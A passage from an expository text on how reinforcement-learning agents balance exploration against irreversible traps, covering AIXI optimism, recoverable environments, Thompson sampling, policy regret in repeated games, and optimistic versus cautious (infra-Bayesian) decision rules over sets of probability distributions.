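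Exaggerated hopes can help. In an example from Sunehag and Hutter, an agent stands at the left end of a line of six positions. Staying there earns 0 a step, the four positions in the middle cost 1 a step, and the far end either earns or costs 1 a step. With equal weights on the two possibilities and γ = 0.9, the walk isn't worth the risk, although it would be if the agent knew that the far end was good. Now add a third possibility, in which the far end earns an enormous reward. The agent walks over to look, finds no enormous reward, and stays if the far end turns out to be good. They prove a general version. If the mixture gives the true environment some weight, and from some time on never promises less than the true environment could deliver, AIXI's value converges to the best possible. (Optimistic agents, which get this effect from a decision rule instead of a well-chosen mixture, belong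 to the theory of choosing with several distributions.)

### Heaven and hell

The cautious trainer could have tried a gallop at a cost of 10. Other experiments can lead to far greater losses. Hutter's "heaven and hell" example has two actions and two environments. In the first environment, action 1 leads to heaven, where every later reward is 1, and action 2 leads to hell, where every later reward is 0. In the second, the actions' effects are swapped. The agent can't leave heaven or hell.

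The agent must choose its first action without evidence, and any evidence it gets afterwards comes too late to help. If it takes action 1 with probability p, its expected average reward is p in the first environment and 1 − p in the second. At least one of these is no more than 1/2, while someone who knew the environment would get 1 in either, so the agent's expected loss after m steps is at least m/2 in the worse case. By contrast, a passive forecaster's extra loss becomes negligible as a share of the total.

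Caution doesn't help. Sunehag and Hutter consider an agent that first rules out every action that leads to disaster in at least one environment on its list. Here that rules out both actions, so the agent has to allow them again and choose anyway. They conclude that no agent can guarantee good outcomes in general, and that proofs about learning need to be read with this in mind. For example, a proof may limit the number of times an agent acts much worse than it could have from its current position. An agent that destroys itself at the first opportunity meets this standard from then on, because it can no longer do any better.

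### Environments that allow recovery

A guarantee therefore requires some assumption about the environment, and one such assumption is that success is possible. Sunehag and Hutter (2011) consider an agent that maximises the expected *share* of the best attainable reward and gives positive weight to every environment on a countable list. If there are policies whose share approaches 1 in every environment on the list, the agent's share approaches 1 too. There are no such policies in heaven and hell, and the theorem does not determine which lists have them.

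Ryabko and Hutter (2008), in *On the Possibility of Learning in Reactive Environments with Arbitrary Dependence*, look for conditions on the environments themselves. They judge a policy by its long-run average reward per step. If the average never settles down, they use the highest level it keeps returning to. An environment is *recoverable* if, after any finite series of actions, some policy still reaches the highest long-run average available at the start, a condition that hell violates.

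Recovery also has to be quick. Imagine two people in the same environment. One has acted optimally from the beginning. The other has made k arbitrary moves and then learns what the environment is. Let B and A be what they earn over the following n steps. The environment is *value-stable* if the latecomer has a policy for which

P(B − A > d(k, ε) + nε) ≤ φ(n, ε),

where d(k, ε) becomes negligible compared with k as k grows, and the probabilities φ(n, ε) have a finite sum over n. (Strictly, B is a fixed benchmark, which one can think of as the first person's expected earnings.) In other words, the latecomer almost catches up, and the cost of k bad moves grows more slowly than k.

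They illustrate the difference with an endless row of slot machines. The player can use the current machine, move up one place or move down one place. Suppose the first machine always pays 1 and the others never pay. Someone who has moved up a thousand places needs a thousand moves to get back. She can still reach a long-run average of 1, so the environment is recoverable, but the reward she loses grows in proportion to the length of her mistake, so it isn't value-stable. It would be value-stable if moving down took her straight back to the first machine.

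Ryabko and Hutter prove that for any countable list of value-stable environments, a single policy achieves the best long-run average in all of them. When nothing is random, the policy works roughly like this:

1. Take the first environment on the list that is consistent with the history, and act on it until the average reward is close to what it promises.
2. Find another consistent environment that promises a higher average, and act on that one for a while.
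3. If the higher average doesn't materialise, cross that environment off and try the next. If it does, go back to the first and try to get closer to its promised average, then alternate between the two until the history contradicts one of them.

The policy keeps making such excursions forever. They don't lower its long-run average, because recovering from each one takes a smaller and smaller share of the time elapsed.

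Passive environments are value-stable because an agent that learns the truth can predict correctly from the next step on. Finite environments are also value-stable if the next state depends only on the current state and action, and the agent can get from any state to any other.

Without the requirement of quick recovery, a set of environments may have no policy that gets the best average in all of them. One of Ryabko and Hutter's examples, retold here as a story about a clerk, shows this. Each day she either works, for a wage of 1, or waits, at first for no pay. In one environment waiting never pays. In each of the others there is a number s, and waiting starts to pay 2 a day once she has worked at least s days and has waited more days in a row than she has worked in total. If she has worked 100 days, she needs 101 days of waiting to find out whether s is 100 or less. If waiting still pays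 nothing, she has earned 100 in 201 days, and s might still be 101 or more. She may miss 2 a day forever if she ever stops testing. But if she keeps testing where waiting never pays, her average falls below 1/2 again and again, although steady work would have brought it to 1.

Whether the set of possible environments is countable also matters. Someone predicting an arbitrary infinite sequence of zeros and ones is in a passive environment, but the set of possible sequences is uncountable, and no policy succeeds on all of them. For every method of prediction, there is a sequence on which it is wrong at every step.

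Where mistakes can be permanent, Ryabko and Hutter offer a weaker guarantee. Under similar conditions, a policy can secure the average reward that is still attainable after the worst history, which is zero in the heaven and hell environment.

### Acting optimally in the limit

Lattimore and Hutter instead compare the agent with the best policy from its present position. Let V*(t) be the most the agent could expect to get from time t on, given everything it has done, and V(t) what it can expect if it keeps its current policy, both discounted and rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. An agent is *strongly asymptotically optimal* if V*(t) − V(t) goes to zero in every environment on the list, and *weakly* so if the difference's average over time goes to zero. A weakly optimal agent can make serious mistakes forever, as long as the fraction of its time they take up goes to zero.

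Even when the list contains only deterministic environments, most of Lattimore and Hutter's results are negative. If an agent's discounting is computable, it can't be strongly optimal in every computable environment. The argument resembles the clerk's problem. Suppose one action always pays 1/2 and the other pays nothing. A strongly optimal agent must eventually stop taking the second action for long runs, because each run would forfeit too much future reward. But in another environment, which looks the same in everything the agent will ever see, a long enough run would unlock a reward of 1 forever. The agent never discovers this, so the difference stays at 1/4 or more.

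Weak optimality is possible for some ways of discounting, but not for an agent that a computer can run. If the agent is a program, another program can simulate it and give a reward of 1 only when the agent's action differs from the simulated one. The agent then always gets 0, although a different action would have earned 1 each time.

If the reward at step k has weight 1/(k(k + 1)), then half of the remaining weight at any time t lies beyond time 2t, so an agent looks further ahead as it gets older. An experiment that takes as long as the agent's whole life so far can then still be worth running. The agent loses too much if it keeps running such experiments and may miss something if it stops, so no agent is even weakly optimal.

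With discounting by a constant factor, Lattimore and Hutter construct a weakly optimal agent, though no computer could run it. Most of the time it acts as if it were in the first environment on its list that fits the history. At step n, with probability 1/n, it starts a burst of random actions that lasts about log n steps. In its first million steps it would start about 14 bursts and spend fewer than 100 steps on them. Because it never stops exploring and the bursts keep getting longer, it eventually tries every finite sequence of actions.

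A simpler method works for random environments as well. In *Thompson sampling*, the agent draws one environment at random according to its current credences and acts as if it were the true one. William Thompson proposed the method in 1933 for choosing between treatments of unknown quality. In *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016) have the agent keep each draw long enough to cover nearly all of its discounted future. At γ = 0.9, for example, 99% of the weight falls within 44 steps. They prove that the expected value of V*(t) − V(t) then goes to zero in every environment on a countable list.

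The trainer who gave her horse a 0.1 chance of being tough would never have galloped it under the Bayesian rule. Under Thompson sampling, she gallops it on one draw in ten on average, and the first gallop shows whether it is tough. Keeping to the same draw for some time matters when a discovery takes several steps, because an agent that made a new draw at every step might set out along the line of six positions and turn back halfway.

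### What these guarantees leave out

All of these definitions compare the agent with what it could still achieve. An agent in hell can achieve nothing, so whatever it does counts as optimal. An agent that wants to be optimal in every environment also has to walk into every possible trap in case there is a reward inside. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues state informally in *On Thompson Sampling and Asymptotic Optimality* that, in general, an agent either gets caught in a trap or isn't asymptotically optimal. If a gallop might have killed the horse, most people would have wanted the trainer to follow her cautious policy, so she isn't simply making a mistake.

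*Regret* measures the losses that an agent brings on itself, as the difference between what it earned over m steps and what the best policy would have earned from the beginning. In an environment with traps, regret can grow in proportion to m. Leike and colleagues prove that it grows more slowly than m if the agent is asymptotically optimal in their sense, the discounting is well behaved, and the environment is recoverable. Their definition of recoverability is stricter than Ryabko and Hutter's. It compares an agent that follows the best policy throughout with one that follows the worst possible policy until time t and then switches to the best. The gap between the discounted rewards they can expect from time t on must go to zero as t grows.

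This is a strong demand if the agent discounts by a constant factor. Suppose a lame horse always needs two weeks to recover. With γ = 0.9, two lost weeks are 1 − 0.9² = 19% of the discounted future, however long the trainer has been at work, so the gap never closes. The gap does close if she looks further ahead as time passes, for instance over a period that grows like the square root of her experience, because two weeks then become a shrinking share of the future she considers.

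None of these results covers how long learning takes, and Thompson sampling can be slow. Leike and colleagues describe a row of slot machines in which the first always pays slightly less than 1, one of the others pays 1, and the rest pay nothing. Suppose the first machine pays 0.99 and there are 100 others. Over 100 plays, an agent that always uses the first machine earns 1 less in total than it would on the best machine. An agent using Thompson sampling searches for the best machine, tries about 50 others on average before finding it, and earns about 50 less.

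Thompson sampling also avoids actions that are useful only for what they reveal. Leike and colleagues attribute this objection to Lattimore and Csaba Szepesvári, who found the same fault in optimistic agents. For example, a vet could scan the horse for a small fee and say whether it is tough. The best policy for a horse known to be tough doesn't include a scan, and neither does the best policy for a horse known to be delicate. Thompson sampling always follows one of these policies, so it never orders the scan. The Bayesian rule orders it whenever the information is worth the fee.

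### Regret against an opponent who reacts

When the environment contains other players, people often measure learning by a different kind of regret, and it can miss most of what a player has lost. Take a repeated prisoner's dilemma with these payoffs to the learner:

| Learner | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| Defect | 5 | 1 |

The opponent plays *tit-for-tat*, cooperating in the first round and then copying the learner's previous move. A learner who always defects gets 5 in the first round and 1 in every later round, or 104 over 100 rounds.

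*Ordinary regret* (or external regret) compares this total with what the best fixed action would have earned against the moves that the opponent actually made. He cooperated once and then defected 99 times. Against those moves, cooperating throughout would have earned 3 and defecting throughout would have earned 104, which is the learner's total, so her regret is zero. *Policy regret* compares her total with what the best fixed action would have earned if the opponent had responded to it. If she had cooperated throughout, he would have too, and she would have earned 300, so her policy regret is 196, or nearly 2 a round.

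The two measures also give different results for the learner who always cooperates. She earns 300 in 100 rounds, within 2 points of the maximum possible against this opponent. But he cooperated in every round, and always defecting against those same moves would have earned 500, so her ordinary regret is 200. Driving ordinary regret to zero would mean giving up mutual cooperation for a worse outcome.

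Ordinary regret holds the opponent's moves fixed, repeating the reasoning that favored skipping the boiler service. It also corresponds to stability in performative prediction. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games (2018)* points out that ordinary regret makes sense if the opponent's moves don't depend on the learner's, but has no natural interpretation if the opponent adapts. The regret that Leike and colleagues study already accounts for this adaptation, since it is based on what another policy would have earned given how the environment would have responded to that policy.

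*Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (Arora, Dekel and Tewari, 2012) introduced policy regret for a learner who sees only the payoff of the action she takes. It proves that no algorithm can guarantee policy regret that grows more slowly than the number of rounds against an opponent with unlimited memory. This is because, as in heaven and hell, such an opponent can make every later payoff depend on the first move, which the learner has to make before she knows anything about him.

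If the opponent remembers only the last m rounds, low policy regret is possible. Arora and colleagues give a general way to convert any algorithm with slowly growing ordinary regret into one with slowly growing policy regret. The learner divides the game into blocks longer than m, repeats one action throughout each block, and lets the original algorithm treat each block as a single round. Against tit-for-tat, with blocks of ten rounds, the totals are:

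| Action in this block | After a block of cooperation | After a block of defection |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 30 | 27 |
| Defect | 14 | 10 |

Defecting always looked better by 1 or 2 points in each round, but cooperating is better by at least 16 points in each block, because the opponent now reacts to an action mostly within the block where the learner took it.

Playing in blocks slows learning. Suppose the original algorithm's regret grows like the square root of the number of rounds, and the learner plays T rounds in blocks of length b. There are T/b blocks, and the stakes in each are b times as large, so the original algorithm contributes about b√(T/b) = √(Tb). The opponent's leftover reactions at the start of each block add about mT/b. Longer blocks increase the first term and reduce the second. For a fixed memory m, the total is smallest when b is about T^(1/3), and it then grows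 like T^(2/3). With a million rounds, m = 1 and blocks of 100, each term is about 10,000, or 0.01 a round, ignoring constant factors. The original algorithm's ordinary regret would be about 1,000 in total.

Researchers are now extending these ideas to games in which each round is a sequence of decisions. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games (2026)* considers a learner who follows one policy for a whole episode, without seeing the full state of the game, and an opponent whose policy depends on the learner's last m policies. If the learner keeps the same policy for m episodes, the opponent's response stops changing. Policy regret compares the learner's results with what the best fixed policy would have achieved against the opponent's eventual response to it. The alternatives are again complete policies, and each has its own probabilities because the opponent would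 have responded to it differently.

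## Choosing with a set of probability distributions

The trainer who gave her horse a 0.1 chance of being tough never found out that it was tough. Agents that plan only a few steps ahead are even more likely to pass up a useful trial.

An agent that sees a bet's outcome only if it accepts the bet has a reason to accept more bets than it would based on expected value alone. For such agents, Sunehag and Hutter relax the axioms that lead to a single probability distribution. The agent can then keep several distributions and judge each option by the distribution that gives it the highest expected value.

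### Four weaker conditions

The new conditions are mostly about the bets that the agent rejects:

- *Disjoint completeness*: every bet is either acceptable or rejectable, and never both.
- *Optimism*: if x is rejectable, then −x is not.
- *Combination of rejections*: if x and y are rejectable, and λ and γ are positive numbers, then λx + γy is rejectable.
- *Sure losses*: if xₖ < 0 for every outcome k, then x is rejectable.

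Together, the first two conditions require an agent that rejects a bet to accept its opposite. The strict axioms also required an agent that accepts a bet to reject its opposite, but here the agent may accept the opposite too. A combination of accepted bets also no longer has to be acceptable.

Suppose a bettor thinks Ash's chance of winning could be anything from 0.4 to 0.6, and rejects a bet only if it loses on average at every probability in that range. She will pay up to 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if Ash wins, because that price is fair if his chance is 0.6. She will also sell the ticket for as little as 40 cents, because that price is fair if his chance is 0.4. Under the strict axioms, her highest buying price would equal her lowest selling price.

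### From rejected bets to a set of distributions

With two outcomes, her rejected bets form a wedge in the plane that is narrower than a half-plane, and she accepts everything outside it. The wedge has two edges, and their slopes give the probabilities 0.4 and 0.6. Sunehag and Hutter's Theorem 6 extends this to any finite number of outcomes:

1. By combination, the rejectable bets form a convex cone. By the optimism condition, the cone isn't the whole space.
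2. Let P be the set of all nonzero vectors p for which Σ pᵢxᵢ ≤ 0 for every rejectable bet x. Each p defines a half-space that contains the cone, and a closed convex cone is exactly the region that all these half-spaces share.
3. The cone contains all the sure losses, so no pᵢ can be negative. Dividing each p by its total turns it into a probability distribution.
4. By completeness, the agent accepts every bet outside the cone.

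If Z is the set of acceptable bets, then

{x : Σ pᵢxᵢ > 0 for some p in P} ⊆ Z ⊆ {x : Σ pᵢxᵢ ≥ 0 for some p in P}.

So she accepts a bet if at least one distribution in P gives it a positive expected value. Sunehag and Hutter add that P never needs more members than there are outcomes. This is true for two outcomes but not for three. The distributions over three outcomes form a triangle, and if P consists of the four corners of a square inside it, removing any corner would change which bets she accepts.

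To choose among several bets, the agent takes the one with the highest best-case expected value. If the action influences the outcome, each member of P supplies a separate distribution for every action, and the agent picks the option j that maximises

max over p in P of Σᵢ pᵢʲxᵢʲ,

where xᵢʲ is what option j pays in outcome i and pᵢʲ is the probability of i under that option.

Suppose the boiler owner is sure that an unserviced boiler has a 0.20 chance of breaking down. She has heard two opinions about a $60 service, one that it lowers the chance to 0.05 and one that it does nothing. Servicing is worth −110 if the first opinion is right and −260 if the second is, while leaving the boiler alone is worth −200. Under the optimistic rule, she compares −110 with −200 and books the service. If she judged each option by its worst case, she would compare −260 with −200 and leave the boiler alone.

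### Best case, worst case and average

Sunehag and Hutter illustrate the rule with options whose returns lie in known ranges:

| Option | Range of returns | Worst case | Average with uniform beliefs | Best case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 to 0.3 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.3 |
| B | 0.7 to 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.75 | 0.8 |
| C | 0.2 to 0.85 | 0.2 | 0.525 | 0.85 |

The optimist takes C. The pessimist takes B, and so does someone who maximises expected value with uniform beliefs. None of them takes A, because its best case is worse than B's worst case. But some learning algorithms have phases of pure exploration in which they try the most uncertain option, and in those phases they would choose A over B. Sunehag and Hutter consider this irrational. An optimist checks whether an option is as good as it might be, but doesn't spend time finding out exactly how bad a bad option is.

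Whether C is a sensible choice depends on how many choices are left. Suppose B always pays 0.75 and C pays a fixed but unknown amount, which one trial would reveal. Trying C pays 0.225 less than B on average. There is a 2 in 13 chance that C pays more than B, and in that case it pays 0.05 more on average, so a trial adds about 0.0077 on average to each later choice. Someone who maximises expected value over her whole future would therefore also try C if at least 30 choices remained after the trial. The optimist would try C without this calculation, even if it were her last choice.

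The weaker conditions allow an agent to choose C but don't require it. Sunehag and Hutter count one option as at least as good as another if some distribution in the set favours it. B and C each pass this test against the other, and only A fails. Maximising expected value under any one distribution in the set would therefore be just as acceptable as the optimistic rule. The argument for the optimistic rule has to be based on what it helps an agent learn.

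### Two bets that lose together

The bettor who thinks Ash's chance of winning is between 0.4 and 0.6 is offered two tickets at $1.10 each. The first pays $2 if Ash wins, so it is the bet (0.9, −1.1). She accepts it because its expected value is 0.1 if his chance is 0.6. The second pays $2 if Ash loses, so it is the bet (−1.1, 0.9). She accepts it too, because its expected value is 0.1 if his chance is 0.4. Together, the tickets cost her $2.20 and pay $2 whether Ash wins or loses.

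Sunehag and Hutter reply that their conditions are for sequential decisions, in which an agent accepts at most one bet at a time and so isn't necessarily vulnerable to such combinations. This reply isn't enough if a bookmaker can offer her the second ticket before the race is run. She could protect herself by taking into account the tickets she already holds. Once she holds the first ticket, her best case is 0.1 if she stops and −0.2 if she buys the other ticket, so she should stop. But the conditions apply to each bet on its own, so taking earlier bets into account is an addition to the theory.

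Now suppose each race is over before the next offer, and the bookmaker alternates between the two tickets. If Ash's true chance is always 0.5, she loses 10 cents a race on average. Her losses end if she narrows her range as the results come in. Once the range is less than 0.1 wide, she can't accept both tickets, and because Ash's chance is 0.5, she will eventually refuse both. With 95% confidence intervals, this takes about 400 races and costs her about $40. That could be a reasonable price for information she can use in many later bets. But she could have watched the races without betting, so the reply is convincing only if betting is the only way to learn. If Ash's chance changes unpredictably within the range, she never learns enough to stop, and her losses have no limit.

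### The cautious rule

In 1989 the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave axioms for the opposite and better-known rule, which judges each option by its *lowest* expected utility over the set. Sunehag and Hutter obtain a version of this rule by swapping acceptable and rejectable bets in their conditions. The agent then accepts a bet only if it is worth taking under every distribution in the set.

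This rule accounts for the common choices in Ellsberg's urn, which holds 30 red balls and 60 that are green or blue in unknown proportions. A $100 bet on "red" is worth $33, while a bet on "green" is worth nothing in the worst case. A bet on "green or blue" is worth $67 whatever the proportions, while "red or blue" is worth $33 in the worst case. So the cautious chooser, like many people, prefers "red" to "green" and "green or blue" to "red or blue".

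Although she can't be led into a sure loss, she can miss a sure gain. If she puts Ash's chance of winning between 0.4 and 0.6, she won't pay 90 cents for a ticket that pays $2 if he wins, or 90 cents for one that pays $2 if he loses, even though buying both would earn her 20 cents for certain.

New information can also make her abandon a good plan. Suppose she has to choose between "green or blue" and "red or blue" after hearing whether the ball is blue. Beforehand, she plans to take "green or blue" whatever she hears. Then she learns that the ball isn't blue. If she updates every distribution by Bayes' rule, the chance of green could be zero, but the chance of red is at least 1/3, so she switches to "red or blue".

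### Environments that are not on the list

Researchers in AI alignment have adopted the cautious rule for agents that can't describe their environment exactly. Guarantees for Bayesian agents usually assume that the true environment is among the hypotheses the agent considers. In an interview with AXRP (2021), Vanessa Kosoy described *infra-Bayesianism*, which she developed with Alexander Appel, as a framework for cases where that assumption fails. Such cases are hard to avoid when the environment contains the agent itself or other agents as complex as it is.

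The commuter with an umbrella considered only two hypotheses, that it rains on 10% of days or on 60%. Suppose it actually rains on 25%, often enough to make the umbrella worth carrying. After a year with 91 wet days, she is practically certain of the 10% hypothesis because it fits better than the other, so she leaves the umbrella at home. Further evidence won't correct her. If one of her hypotheses had been only that the chance of rain is between 0.2 and 0.7, it would have been true. Applying the cautious rule to that hypothesis, she would carry the umbrella, because carrying it lowers her utility by 0.1, whereas going without could lower her utility by 0.35 on average.

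Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, study agents whose hypotheses all have this form. A model M gives each action a a convex set M(a) of distributions over what the agent may observe. In every round, nature may choose any distribution in the set, even one that depends on what the agent has done so far. Let f(a) be the lowest expected reward of action a over M(a). Over T rounds, the agent's regret against M is the largest possible value of

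T × max f(a) − (its expected total reward)

in any environment that obeys M. The agent has to keep its regret low for every model on its list. It is cautious about what each model leaves open, but it still has to find out which models are true.

For example, if a model guarantees a reward of 0.4 from one action, an agent that averages 0.4 has no regret against that model, even if another action would have earned 0.7. But if the list includes a second true model, which guarantees 0.6 from the other action, the agent must average close to 0.6 to keep its regret low. Appel and Kosoy make the general point that low regret on every model lets an agent exploit an environment that isn't hostile. As the example shows, though, the agent may still miss higher rewards that no model on its list guarantees.

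Appel and Kosoy prove regret bounds for two special cases. In one, each round is an episode with a finite number of states, and regret grows roughly like √T, where T is the number of episodes. The best earlier bound grows like T^(2/3). For a million episodes, √T is 1,000 and T^(2/3) is 10,000, ignoring the other factors in the bounds. The method isn't computationally efficient, and they leave open whether an efficient one can achieve √T.

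### A working cautious agent

In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) describe what they call the first working implementation of an infra-Bayesian agent. It handles problems with finitely many outcomes and no changing state.

Their agent avoids the change of plan in Ellsberg's urn by remembering what its options would have paid in the cases that the news has ruled out. Each distribution μ comes with a weight λ and an offset b, and values a plan with payoff f at

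λ E_μ[f] + b.

When the agent learns that the ball isn't blue, it adds each distribution's value for the blue case to b. Before rescaling, "green or blue" is worth 100 × P(green) + 100 × P(blue), which is still $67 under every distribution. "Red or blue" is worth 100 × P(red) + 100 × P(blue), which may be as low as $33. The agent therefore keeps to its plan.

In one experiment, the agent chooses between two slot machines. Machine 1 pays out with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and machine 2 with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. The probabilities can change at every step for unknown reasons, so past results don't help predict them. The cautious agent always plays machine 2, which guarantees it an average of at least 0.4. Aryal and colleagues compare it with Bayesian agents that are certain each machine's probability is at a particular end of its range, some of which choose machine 1.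 They acknowledge that a Bayesian with uniform beliefs would also choose machine 2. An optimist would too, because 0.8 is more than 0.7. The experiment therefore shows the danger of a badly chosen prior but gives no reason to prefer the cautious rule to the uniform Bayesian's or the optimist's.

A second experiment is more informative. One machine pays 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. In a "risky" world, the better machine also has a small chance of costing the agent 1,000. The cautious agent assigns no probability to being in a risky world, while each Bayesian agent starts with one. The results for Bayesian agents that always take the action with the highest expected value were:

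| Chance of a risky world | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Cautious | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, assumes 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, assumes 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Cautious | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, assumes 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

Compared with a Bayesian who thinks the world is safe, the cautious agent does far better if the world is risky and far worse if it is safe. Its advantage depends on how wrong the Bayesian is. The figures imply that playing the better machine loses 9.6 on average in a risky world, while avoiding it loses 0.4 in a safe one. So a Bayesian that knows which machine is which will avoid the better one if its probability of a risky world is above 0.04. A designer who can't rule out a 4% risk could get the same caution from an ordinary prior.

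Aryal and colleagues also test the agent on Newcomb's problem, with $1 in the transparent box and up to $10 in the opaque one. The agent takes only the opaque box whenever the predictor is more than 55% accurate, which is the better policy. But they tell the agent exactly how the prediction depends on its policy, which leaves no uncertainty for it to be cautious about. It chooses the opaque box because it evaluates whole policies instead of single actions, and an evidential decision maker would make the same choice. They note that the agent handles only small sets of hypotheses and that its regret still grows in proportion to time.

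### What optimism guarantees

AIXI's guarantee depended on a single mixture that gives the truth some weight and after some point never predicts too little reward, which is hard to ensure. Sunehag and Hutter prove that if the agent follows the optimistic rule with a finite set of mixtures, only one of them has to predict enough reward at any given time, and it can be a different one each time. Every mixture must still give the truth some weight.

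This works because all the mixtures' forecasts become accurate for the policy that the agent follows, so their estimates of that policy's value are all close to the true value. The agent chose this policy because no mixture gave a higher estimate for any other policy, and some mixture gives an estimate at least as high as the best policy's true value. So the agent's policy must be nearly as good as the best.

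Optimism can also limit the number of mistakes in deterministic environments. In Sunehag and Hutter's *Optimistic Agents Are Asymptotically Optimal* (2012), the agent starts with a finite list of environments that includes the true one. It picks the environment where the highest reward is possible and follows the best policy for it. When an observation contradicts that environment, the agent crosses it off and picks again. If nothing ever contradicts it, the agent earns all the reward it expected, which is at least as much as any policy could have earned in the true environment.

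The agent can therefore make a serious mistake only shortly before a contradiction. With n environments on the list, their 2015 bound on the number of steps at which the agent's value falls more than ε short of the best possible is

(n − 1) × (−log(ε(1 − γ))) / (1 − γ).

With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, this is about 46 steps for each false environment, or 414 for a list of ten.

The bound is useless when the list of environments is long, so Sunehag and Hutter also consider environments built from *laws*, rules that each predict only part of an observation. Suppose the agent observes ten features that are each fixed at 0 or 1. There are 1,024 possible environments but only 20 laws, one for each value of each feature. Each contradiction removes a law and every environment that relies on it. After at most ten contradictions, only the true environment remains, and the bound falls from about 47,000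 steps to about 460.

If the environments are random, observations may never rule one out completely. The agent instead drops an environment when the history's probability under it falls below z times the history's highest probability under any environment. With ten environments and z = 0.001, the agent keeps the true environment with probability at least 0.991, and if it does, the agent's value comes within any chosen margin of the best possible.

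*Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, a 2022 paper on when rewards can express an agent's goals, concludes from this work that maximising expected utility can be strictly worse than optimism. This is true if we judge an agent by how well it eventually acts in every environment on its list. But it does not show that an expected-value maximiser is mistaken given her own beliefs. An optimist who tries a gallop at a credence of 0.1 still expects to lose by it on average.

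### When a trial can be fatal

The optimistic trainer gallops her horse because she would get 60 if it is tough, and she loses only 10 if it is delicate. Now suppose a gallop would kill a delicate horse, and she would lose 1,000. She would still gallop it, because the best case is still 60. Under this rule, neither the size of the possible loss nor how likely she thinks it is affects her choice, as long as "tough" remains on her list.

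The guarantees don't protect her, because once the horse is dead she makes no further mistakes by their standard. Appel and Kosoy avoid this problem in their regret bounds by assuming that the same models apply afresh in every round, so no action can permanently reduce what the agent can earn.

Sunehag and Hutter suggest letting a pessimist rule out dangerous actions first. This would save the delicate horse, but the trainer would never learn that a tough one was tough, because the only test is the gallop that could kill the horse. If the most she could lose from a gallop were 10, she could decide that this isn't a disaster and allow it. She therefore has to decide how large a loss she would accept in order to learn, because the axioms don't settle that.

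In the experiment with the risky slot machine, the pessimist would at first rule out both machines, because either could be the dangerous one. Aryal and colleagues' cautious agent had to play before it knew which machine was dangerous. Its median regret of 9.6 in mostly risky worlds is the average loss from playing the dangerous machine once.
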